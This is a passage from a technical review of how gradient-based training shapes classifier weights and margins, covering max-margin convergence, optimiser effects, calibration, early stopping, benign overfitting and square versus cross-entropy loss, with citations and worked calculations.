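Bao's theorem applies to linear two-class models with inputs of length at most 1. It bounds 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction, which is the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Early in training, the upper and lower bounds are each a constant minus a multiple of log log t, where t is training time. The proof covers gradient flow on the exponential and logistic losses, and gradient descent with small steps on the exponential loss.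 In two simulations on small datasets, the direction of the weights levelled off long before their norm stopped growing noticeably.

The theorem guarantees much less alignment than the simulations show. It applies only until the cosine reaches about γ, or √γ for the most favourable datasets. For γ = 0.1, these cosines correspond to angles of 84° and 72°, far from the max-margin direction. Bao calls this "weak alignment" and leaves open whether a proof can reach the higher values seen in practice. The explicit time bounds are also far too large to be useful. For γ = 0.1, the bound on the time needed to raise the cosine by 0.1 exceeds exp(exp(199)). The theorem describes the shape of the early curve, but it does not explain why real runs align within a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

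### Deep networks

In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the margins by c^L. Margins that grow like log t therefore require a weight norm that grows only like the L-th root of log t. Lyu and Li prove this, along with a statement about the direction, under four assumptions:

- The network's output is regular enough for the chain rule to hold along the training path, which includes ReLU networks.
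- The network is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
- At some time t_0 the total training loss is already below a threshold (log 2 for cross-entropy) that guarantees that every training example is classified correctly.

These suffice for gradient flow. For gradient descent, Lyu and Li also need a small enough step size and a network that is twice continuously differentiable in its weights away from zero, which rules out ReLU. Their rates are tight, meaning that upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors:

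- The loss falls like 1/(T (log T)^(2−2/L)).
- The weight norm grows like (log T)^(1/L).

Here T is the elapsed time for gradient flow, or the sum of the step sizes for gradient descent. With L = 1 the formulas reduce to the rates for linear models, 1/T and log T. Between T = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, log T doubles and so, up to constants, does a linear model's weight norm. The norm of a three-layer network grows by only 26% and that of a ten-layer network by 7%, so a deep network's weight norm can look almost flat even while it is growing without bound.

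The proof is short for gradient flow on the exponential loss ℒ = Σ exp(−q_n), where q_n is the margin of example n. Let r be the weight norm. Euler's identity from the previous section gives

w·dw/dt = L Σ exp(−q_n) q_n ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ)

The inequality holds because no single term exp(−q_n) exceeds ℒ, so every margin is at least log(1/ℒ). The loss falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖², which is at least (w·dw/dt)²/r². Dividing by ℒ log(1/ℒ) turns the rate at which the loss falls into the growth rate of log log(1/ℒ), and the two inequalities together give

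d/dt log log(1/ℒ) ≥ L (w·dw/dt)/r² = L d/dt log r

So log(1/ℒ) grows proportionally at least as fast as r^L, and the ratio log(1/ℒ)/r^L never decreases. This ratio is a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by r^L. With N training examples, the two differ by at most log N / r^L, which goes to zero as the weights grow.

The ratio rises but cannot exceed the largest possible normalised margin, so it converges, and r^L becomes proportional to log(1/ℒ). The gradient's length is then proportional to ℒ r^(L−1), and so to ℒ (log(1/ℒ))^(1−1/L). Squaring the gradient's length gives the speed at which the loss falls, and solving the resulting differential equation gives the two formulas above.

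The result on direction is weaker than the one for linear models. Lyu and Li show that any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. These conditions guarantee the best margin in a linear model, but the problem is not convex for a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which the limit isn't the global optimum. They also construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction keeps circling and never converges. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that gradient flow converges in direction for homogeneous networks built from standard operations, but they left the non-homogeneous case open.

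Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the loss fell below 10^−800. The networks with bias terms behaved similarly, though the theorem does not cover them because they are not homogeneous.

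Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove a theorem for networks that are not exactly homogeneous. The network must be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its departure from exact scaling grows more slowly with the weight norm than its leading term. Consider the network a·ReLU(bx) + bx, where the second term is a direct path from input to output. Multiplying both weights by c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by only c, so for large weights the network behaves as if it were homogeneous of order 2. The definition covers bias terms, residual connections, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and standard image architectures such as ResNet without batch normalisation. It excludes softmax attention, which most language models use, and normalisation layers of any kind.

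For these networks, Cai and colleagues prove the same rates as Lyu and Li, with L replaced by the order of the leading term. They also prove that the direction converges and, under an extra smoothness condition, that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the network's leading term alone. The results are for two classes and the exponential loss. They extend to gradient descent on twice-differentiable networks with any fixed step size, as long as the loss is already small compared with the inverse of that step size.

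This theorem requires a stricter starting condition. The loss must be so small that the smallest margin exceeds a bound on the network's departure from homogeneity at its current norm. If the leading term can separate the data, scaling up the separating weights far enough meets the condition for gradient flow. Cai and colleagues also prove that gradient flow from zero initialisation reaches such weights for one two-layer network with residual connections, trained on symmetric and linearly separable data. In general, though, both this theorem and Lyu and Li's assume that the training data have already been fitted. Showing that training gets that far takes a separate proof of convergence from initialisation.

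### How the optimiser changes the direction

Gradient descent favours margins relative to the Euclidean norm because its steps are themselves multiples of the gradient. In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum (a running average of past gradients) or using random batches left the limiting direction unchanged, and later proofs confirmed this for small enough steps. Adam can behave differently. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by

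√v + ε

where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small stability constant that prevents division by zero.

If ε is zero and the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1 for every weight, so all the weights move by about the same amount. Suppose there is one training example, (3, 1), with label +1. Gradient descent from zero moves along (3, 1), which gives the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm. Adam with ε = 0 moves along (1, 1), which gives the largest margin for a given max norm (the largest absolute value of any weight). With both weights capped at 1, (1, 1) gives a margin of 4, while (3, 1), scaled down to (1, 1/3), gives 3.33.

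With a positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. The denominator is then nearly constant, and Adam's steps become multiples of the averaged gradient. Earlier work had established the max-norm limit for zero ε and the Euclidean limit for positive ε. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long the change takes for a small positive ε. It analyses Adam on the full training set with step sizes proportional to 1/(t+1)^a, for a between 1/3 and 1.

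The steps change first, becoming gradient-like when the loss has fallen to about ε and the smallest margin is about log(1/ε). With PyTorch's default of ε = 10^−8, that margin is roughly 18. For a below 1, reaching it takes on the order of (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)) steps. The classifier is still almost optimal for the max norm at this point.

The classifier itself changes much later. The weights already have a norm of order log(1/ε), so they must move a comparable distance further before their direction changes noticeably. In the gradient-like phase, the distance travelled grows only like the logarithm of the summed step sizes, so both that sum and the number of steps must reach a power of 1/ε. If a = 1, the summed step sizes themselves grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. The first change then takes a power of 1/ε steps, and the change in the classifier takes a number exponential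 in a power of 1/ε.

Fan and Szepesvári checked these predictions on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions, with a = 1/2. At ε = 10^−11, the smallest value they tested, the steps were within about 6% of a pure gradient step, but 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained. The max-norm description is therefore likely to be the relevant one for any linear classifier whose training stops at an ordinary loss, even though the Euclidean description is correct in the limit. The theorems do not cover random batches, constant step sizes or neural networks.

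Random batches can change the outcome for other optimisers too. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that step in the direction that best matches the gradient, where the step's length, measured in a chosen norm, doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The max norm gives SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The spectral norm, the largest singular value of a weight matrix, gives the core of Muon, a recent optimiser for large language models. If each step uses the gradient of the whole training set and the step sizes decrease suitably, each method converges to the largest margin relative to its own norm.

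With smaller batches and no momentum, these methods can fail to fit separable data at all. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two linearly separable examples, (1, −δ) in class 1 and (δ, −1) in class 2, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both inputs have a positive first coordinate and a negative second one, but their labels are opposite, so SignSGD with one example per batch moves the weights in exactly opposite directions for the two examples. Starting from zero, the weights therefore stay on a single line whatever the step sizes, and every nonzero point on that line misclassifies one of the two examples.

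Momentum averages out such conflicts. Li and colleagues prove that it brings the classifier to an approximate max-margin solution, which improves with larger batches or longer averaging. Their condition is very conservative. Let β be the momentum parameter, m the number of batches per epoch, R a bound on the sum of the absolute feature values of any input, and γ the best possible margin in the chosen norm. The theorem requires

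γ > 2(1 − β) m (m² − 1) R

In one experiment, with ten batches per epoch and β = 0.99, the classifier converged close to the max-margin solution. The theorem does not explain this result, because the right-hand side of its condition is 19.8R here and γ cannot exceed 2R. A second remedy, variance reduction, corrects each batch's gradient with a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch. It provably restores the exact full-batch direction for any batch size, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

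Even when training on single examples succeeds, it may not maximise a margin. Li and colleagues construct a dataset in which the inputs of each class lie along their own axis, at varying distances from the origin. SignSGD and normalised stochastic gradient descent then converge to a direction that depends on how many examples each class has and not on the distances. In both methods, every example produces an update of the same size, however well the model already classifies it. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the update shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so the hardest examples come to dominate.

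### Weight growth before a normalisation layer

The weight norm can also grow for a reason unrelated to cross-entropy. Many networks contain normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's outputs over a batch to have mean 0 and variance 1. If w is the weights of the layer just before a normalisation layer, multiplying w by a positive number c changes nothing downstream (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that such layers add for numerical stability). The loss therefore satisfies ℒ(cw) = ℒ(w), which means it is homogeneous of order 0 in w.

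Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇ℒ(w) = 0, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. Under gradient flow the norm of this layer therefore stays constant. Gradient descent takes finite steps, however, and Bao tracks the norm with the general expansion

‖w(t+1)‖² = ‖w(t)‖² − 2η w(t)·∇ℒ + η²‖∇ℒ‖²

Here the middle term is zero and the last is positive whenever the gradient is nonzero, so the norm grows at every such step. If the weights have norm 5 and the step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new norm of √26, or about 5.10.

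This growth also slows as the norm increases. The loss is the same at w and cw, so the gradient at cw is c times smaller, and its length scales as 1/‖w‖. If the gradient's length at norm 1 stays near a constant g, as it may when random batches keep it noisy, each step adds about η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared norm. The norm then grows like the fourth root of the number of steps t, which eventually exceeds any power of log t. If the gradients shrink to zero fast enough, the norm converges instead.

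On separable data, cross-entropy drives up the last layer's weights even under gradient flow. Growth before a normalisation layer is a side effect of finite steps, and it also occurs with square loss and with data that no classifier can separate. It doesn't change the logits, but it makes later steps change the direction of the layer's weights less. The total weight norm includes both kinds of growth, so the training margins and the norm of the last layer are better for distinguishing them. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, and Soudry and colleagues tracked its norm in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

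## What long training does to test error and test loss

In a linear two-class model, the growth of the weights affects only the test loss, while the slow change in their direction affects both the test loss and the test error. Long training can therefore make a classifier's predicted labels more accurate even as its probabilities get worse.

### A long run on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues published a run with this pattern in 2018. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 epochs, using cross-entropy, random batches, momentum and a constant learning rate.

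| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The last layer's norm doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000. It rose by 6.7 from epoch 50 to 400 and by 7.2 from epoch 400 to 4,000. In both periods it grew by a little over 3 each time the number of epochs increased by a factor of e, so the growth was close to logarithmic. The validation loss more than doubled, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, despite a temporary rise at epoch 200.

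Most of the improvement in validation error came early. At epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images, the validation error was already down to 9.1%. Over the next 3,600 epochs it fell by another 0.2 points, or about 20 images if the validation set was CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images. The table lists the final error as 8.9%, but the caption to the plotted curves lists it as 8.3%, and this 0.6-point discrepancy is larger than the late improvement. The run is weak evidence that training past zero training error makes a network more accurate, though it is good evidence that validation loss can rise by half without reducing accuracy.

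### Why the validation loss keeps growing

For linear models, the max-margin theorem explains the growth in loss. The weights at time t are ŵ log t, where ŵ is the max-margin vector, plus a remainder that is bounded for almost every dataset. If ŵ misclassifies a validation example with margin −a, the example's margin at time t is −a log t plus a bounded term. The logistic loss at margin m, log(1 + exp(−m)), always exceeds −m, so the loss on this example grows at least like a log t. For a = 0.5, a log t is about 3.5 at t = 1,000 and 6.9 at t = 1,000,000.

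The loss on every example that ŵ classifies correctly goes to zero. For large t, the average validation loss is therefore roughly

log t × the average of max(0, −m̂)

where m̂ is an example's margin under ŵ. A single misclassified example makes this grow without limit, though the growth may be too small to notice. One such example with a = 0.5 among 10,000 adds only 0.0007 to the average by t = 1,000,000.

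In the CIFAR-10 run the effect was large. If the misclassified images had accounted for all of the validation loss at epoch 4,000, their average loss would have been 1.18/0.089, or 13.3, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class. The same calculation for epoch 50 gives a loss of 4.2 and a probability of 1.5%. Both losses are upper limits, because the correctly classified images must have contributed some of the total.

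Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. They also expect the error to keep improving on many datasets as the margin grows. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it only concerns margins on the training examples.

One run can't show which change caused which effect, because the norm, the direction of the weights, the hidden-layer features and the training time all changed together. Scaling up the last layer, including any biases, doesn't change which logit is largest, so its norm can't explain the falling error. The cause of the rising loss is less clear. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the last layer's norm grew by 36% and the validation loss by 53%. Growth in earlier layers, which also scales the logits, could explain the difference, but so could a change in direction that made the remaining mistakes worse. A better test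 would compare the saved networks' losses after rescaling each network's logits to minimise its loss.

### Rescaling the logits

After training, temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. The order of the logits stays the same, so the error does too.

Write β for 1/T. The loss on one example is then log Σ exp(βz_k) − βz_y, where y is the correct class. Its slope with respect to β is

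Σ p_k z_k − z_y

where p_k are the probabilities at that scale. At the best β these slopes average to zero, so the correct class's logit is, on average, as large as the model's own probabilities imply. In an overconfident model it is smaller than that, and reducing β closes the gap. The loss is convex in β, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the loss such a correction can remove. If we group the test inputs by the probabilities the model gives them, and replace each group's probabilities with its actual class frequencies, the loss that remains is the refinement error and the reduction is the calibration error.

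Of the ten test examples with logits (2, 1, 0), nine are in class 1 and one is in class 2, so the class frequencies are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The entropy of these frequencies, 0.325, is the refinement error. The rest of the test loss is calibration error, which is 0.183 for the original logits, 0.018 when they are doubled and 0.675 when they are multiplied by ten. The best single scaling factor still leaves a calibration error of 0.009, because one factor cannot match all three frequencies.

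Under stronger assumptions, rescaling removes the calibration error completely. Berta and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs are Gaussian with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier then has an "expertise level" a, which depends only on the direction of its weights, and an error rate of Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It also has a "confidence level" proportional to the weight norm. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal.

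An error rate of 10%, for example, corresponds to an expertise level of 2.56. If the weights grow until the confidence level is 5.13, every logit is twice as large as it should be, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. Dividing the logits by 2 corrects the confidence exactly. On separable data, cross-entropy training eventually increases the norm until the confidence level is too high.

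The two parts of the loss also reach their minima at different times. In a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues found that the refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the ordinary validation loss did. They therefore recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They tested this rule with two network architectures on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. The rule gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by ordinary validation loss and applying temperature scaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, while results on smaller ones were noisy.

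Their rule accounts for how confident each prediction is, which the validation error ignores. On the tabular data, stopping training based on accuracy often led to a poor test loss, even after rescaling. But the image networks trained for only 300 epochs, with weight decay, so these experiments don't show what happens when the weights grow unrestricted for thousands of epochs.

### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

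In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that accurate neural networks were systematically overconfident and that temperature scaling was a simple, effective remedy. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this and other standard methods assume one correct label per example. If annotators disagree about an image, these methods match the model's confidence to the chosen label and ignore the spread of opinion.

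Newer image models are often underconfident instead, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent architectures with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the recent ones were underconfident. It measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. ConvNeXt, one of the recent models, had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

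Networks trained with cross-entropy therefore need not be overconfident. The recent models had extensive pretraining and strong regularisation. Label smoothing and weight decay can both keep logits small, but we cannot tell from comparing finished models which factor made the recent ones underconfident.

Temperature scaling also depends on the held-out data resembling the data the model is later used on. On corrupted versions of the ImageNet images, it raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence. EVA's original underconfidence had helped offset this difference, but temperature scaling removed it.

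For language models, the stage of training matters more. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are nearly always well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answer directly, even if they have a billion weights or fewer. Further training to follow instructions can break this calibration, and base models are underconfident when they reason step by step on mathematics problems.

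*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that such post-training makes models less well calibrated. One proposed cause is that the reward models used in reinforcement learning give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. This mechanism does not depend on cross-entropy's lack of a minimum, so a chatbot's overconfidence is weak evidence that its weights have grown too large.

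### Early stopping with noisy labels

Rescaling the logits cannot fix weights that point in a bad direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that late training can make both the predicted probabilities and the predicted labels worse. In their setting, inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and an input x has label +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−v·x)), where v is a fixed vector of true weights. The labels are noisy, so even a classifier with weights v makes mistakes at a rate that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. But the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every training label, including the noisy ones.

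In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, test loss and test error both fell at first, then rose once gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

Growth in the weight norm causes part of the damage. If the norm goes to infinity and the direction converges, the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1 for almost every input. The true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the predictions differ from them however large the dataset is. For example, where the true probability is 0.8, a predicted probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.04. The test loss goes to infinity because every input has some chance of carrying the label whose predicted probability goes to 0. This holds for any limiting direction, even that of v, though in that case dividing the logits by a suitable constant would undo all the damage.

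Stopping early avoids the problem. The proof compares the weights with an arbitrary fixed vector u. For gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size η,

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + ℒ(w(t)) ≤ ℒ(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

where ℒ is the average training loss. As long as w(t) has at least as high a training loss as u, the inequality gives ‖w(t) − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so w(t) is at most twice as long as u. If training stops when its loss first reaches that of u, the result fits the training data as well as u does without being much longer than that. Standard statistical bounds then keep the test loss close to the training loss.

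If v has finite length, setting u = v shows that the excess test loss (the amount above that of v) shrinks at least as fast as log n/√n, where n is the number of examples. Wu and colleagues choose u more carefully to show that the excess loss and the calibration error go to zero even when v has infinite length, as long as the logits v·x have finite variance.

The stopping time in the theorem depends on v, which nobody knows in practice. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists, but doesn't prove that a validation set will find it. Another theorem relates early stopping to an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). The weights after t steps lie within 45° of the weights that minimise the penalised loss, and are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long.

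The other part of the damage comes from fitting the noise, and rescaling the weights does not remove it. Wu and colleagues consider problems with n training examples and on the order of n log n dimensions, only a few of which affect the label. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess test error of at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Such classifiers therefore need exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error.

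With early stopping, polynomially many examples are enough. The excess error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. Because the bound on the excess loss shrinks as log n/√n, halving the bound on the excess error takes about 16 times as many examples, ignoring logarithms.

The lower bound relies only on the fact that the max-margin classifier fits every label, so it does not show that the max-margin direction is worse than other directions that fit every label. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for some data the excess error of the max-margin classifier never falls below a fixed constant, which would be a stronger result.

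### When some classifier is always right

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, study the opposite case, in which the whole population is separable. They assume that some weight vector of length 1 gives every possible example a margin of at least γ, with inputs of length at most 1. After T steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss from zero, with step size 1/2, the expected test loss is at most a constant times

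log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n)

The bound falls until T is about n. After that, the second term dominates and grows only with the square of log T, so increasing training from 10,000 steps to 100,000,000 makes that term four times larger. For γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the second term stays below 0.1 until T reaches about 5 × 10^13.

The proof bounds how much the weights would change if one training example were missing. Each step adds at most η/n times the size of that example's gradient to the difference. For the logistic loss, the slope is never larger than the loss, since 1/(1 + exp(m)) ≤ log(1 + exp(−m)). Averaged over the choice of missing example, the total change is therefore at most η/n times the sum of the training losses over all the steps. The average training loss over T steps is of order log²T/(γ²T), so this sum is of order log²T/γ². When the training loss is lower, removing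 one example changes the weights less, which keeps the test loss closer to the training loss.

This is compatible with a validation loss that eventually grows like log t. Even in a separable population, the max-margin classifier for a finite training set may misclassify new examples, but so rarely that the growth takes exponentially long to matter. In the CIFAR-10 run, the validation loss rose by half between epochs 50 and 200, but the bound does not apply there because the network was nonlinear and kept misclassifying about 9% of the validation images.

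The effect of long training also depends on how quickly the loss falls at large margins. If it falls like a power of the margin, 1/m^α, Schliserman and Koren's bound is best at T = n and then worsens by a power of T. For α = 1, the bound at T = n shrinks like n^(−1/3), while the standard margin bound for the limiting direction gives no guarantee. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison suggests that early stopping helps with such losses but doesn't prove that late training does harm.

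### Harmless and harmful fits

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. Wu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen for one family of linear problems, except with exponentially many examples. It does occur for other data, and the results there differ mainly in the geometry of the inputs they consider.

*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025) studies two-layer networks of leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones by a fixed factor. Each input is its class's centre, μ or −μ, plus random noise in p dimensions. The classes can overlap, but the labels are never flipped. Gradient descent on the exponential loss trains the first layer while the second stays fixed.

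If the initial weights and steps are small enough, and the data satisfy certain conditions on their geometry, the direction of the weights converges. The network in that limiting direction has a linear decision boundary, despite its nonlinear units. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each dimension, its test error is about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

√(n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p))

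up to constant factors inside the probability. When p is much larger than n‖μ‖², the error is small only if n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p. Take 100 examples in 100 million dimensions, with each class centre at a distance of 32 from the origin. Ignoring the constants, the formula gives an error of about 16%, although the best linear classifier would make almost no mistakes. If the centres are at a distance of 100, the error is negligible.

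The harm in the first case comes from a bad limiting direction, since the norm does not affect the error and no labels are flipped. Long training may not be the cause either. In so many dimensions the inputs are nearly at right angles, so a linear max-margin classifier is close to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The first gradient step from zero has that same direction. Stopping early would probably not help much, because there are too few examples to locate the class centres.

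Hashimoto conjectures that flipped labels would leave the result unchanged when the centres are close to the origin, but change it substantially when they are far away. The conjecture is based on the linear case, for which Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, found a phase transition in their test error bounds for max-margin classifiers trained on noisy labels.

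A nonlinear network can also fit noise locally. In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) give a two-layer network extra units that initially respond only to inputs in a tiny region of the sphere. Training produces a smooth overall fit plus narrow spikes that match the noisy examples. As the dataset grows, the training loss and the excess test loss both go to zero, and both stay low at all sufficiently late training times.

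The result is consistent with the lower bound for linear classifiers because a spike changes predictions only near one training example, whereas a linear classifier has to change its direction, and so its predictions everywhere, to fit a wrong label. The guarantee depends on the special initialisation and on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The weights also converge to a finite limit, unlike those of a classifier trained indefinitely with cross-entropy.

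*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports simulations of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which fitting data with flipped labels was harmless in some settings and harmful in others. The average test loss rose with the share of flipped labels.

### Millions of epochs

Recent experiments have continued training far longer than the 4,000 epochs of the CIFAR-10 run. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reported that test accuracy can collapse late in a ten-million-step run without weight decay. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) studied this decline in a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, and a GPT-2-style transformer learning to combine facts. In all three, test accuracy rose long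 after the network had fitted the training data, then fell while training accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

On modular addition, test accuracy averaged 97% in the good phase and 68% in the late phase, while training accuracy was perfect in both. The MNIST network trained for ten million steps, or two million epochs. In a check on its saved weights, test accuracy averaged 89% in the good phase and 62% in the late phase.

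Scaling all the logits by the same factor cannot lower test accuracy, so the network's predictions must have changed in some other way. Prakash and Martin tested the MNIST network from late in training on images with shuffled pixels and on random noise. It assigned most of the shuffled images to a few classes and almost all of the noise to class 5. They conclude that its predictions had come to depend heavily on the overall magnitude of the input and less on the shape of the digit.

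The MNIST runs used square loss, so cross-entropy's lack of a minimum can't have caused the decline. The runs were also unusual in having few training images, initial weights eight times the usual size, and a constant learning rate in AdamW, a variant of Adam. The decline shows that very long training can damage predictions, but it doesn't show that weight growth driven by cross-entropy does so.

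Weight decay reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a smaller drop in accuracy when the MNIST network was trained with weight decay, and Prakash and Martin found the same. The GPT-2-style transformer's performance declined even with a small amount of weight decay throughout training. These papers study closely related runs, so they count as one line of evidence. Nobody has yet shown how often the collapse occurs in networks trained with ordinary settings.

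## Whether losses with a finite minimum classify better

If growing weights make classifiers less accurate, a loss with a finite minimum should make them more accurate. Researchers have tried replacing cross-entropy with square loss, and keeping cross-entropy while limiting the weights or the logits. In the main comparisons, accuracy usually changes by less than a percentage point. These experiments don't isolate the effect of weight growth, however, because every alternative changes other things too.

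### Square loss in language, speech and vision

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained ten kinds of network with square loss and with cross-entropy. The language models included Transformer-XL and a fine-tuned BERT. The speech recognisers were recurrent networks and transformers, and the image classifiers included ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. They applied square loss directly to the logits, because a softmax layer seemed to impede training. They kept the other published settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate and, for most tasks with many classes, the scale of the square loss. They averaged each result over five random initialisations.

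They report that square loss did at least as well in 22 of 28 tasks. Leaving aside top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, their tables list 27 results:

| Field | Square loss better | Equal | Cross-entropy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Speech | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two losses are within 0.4 percentage points of each other in 19 of the 27 results, and only three gaps exceed one point. Two of those three are on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and both favour square loss. BERT scored 83.8% with square loss and 82.1% with cross-entropy, and a smaller network scored 73.2% and 69.4%. MRPC has only about 1,700 test examples, so each of these accuracies is uncertain by about two points either way, however many initialisations go into the average.

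The third large gap favours cross-entropy. EfficientNet reached 77.0% on ImageNet with cross-entropy and 74.6% with square loss. Training accuracy was also lower with square loss, at 75.1% against 81.4%, so the problem was probably underfitting.

Some of the gains from square loss came from longer training. On the Librispeech speech data, one network had a character error rate of 10.7% after 20 epochs with cross-entropy. With square loss, its error rate was 10.2% after 20 epochs and 9.7% after 30. When both losses had the same number of epochs, square loss did at least as well as cross-entropy in 20 of the 27 results.

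Belkin took the experiments as support for studying models that fit their training labels exactly. A model trained with cross-entropy can do this only as its weights go to infinity, which makes the mathematics harder, and he saw little evidence that cross-entropy classifies better. He compared its popularity to that of the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines in the 1990s. Ryan Rifkin had found in his 2002 thesis that square loss was essentially as good as the hinge loss across a wide range of problems. These results make a good case for square loss as a practical option, but they are not good evidence that diverging weights do harm.

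### Tuning, many classes and rescaled targets

Hui and Belkin's tuning could have favoured either loss. The architectures and most settings came from work with cross-entropy, but they adjusted the learning rate and the loss scale only for square loss. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tuned each loss separately and trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each. Square loss reached a top-1 accuracy of 77.2% and cross-entropy 77.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Square loss had lower top-5 accuracy, at 92.8% against 93.4%.

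Square loss also needs help when there are many classes. For K classes, Hui and Belkin used the loss

(1/K) × (k(z_y − M)² + the sum of z_j² over the wrong classes j)

where z_y is the correct class's logit. Ordinary square loss has k = M = 1. If all the logits start at zero, the slope with respect to the correct logit is −2kM/K, which for 1,000 classes is only −0.002. The corresponding slope for cross-entropy is −0.999. With the values they chose for ImageNet, k = 15 and M = 30, the slope becomes −0.9. Raising M strengthens this initial push without making the loss more sharply curved, which a higher learning rate alone can't do.

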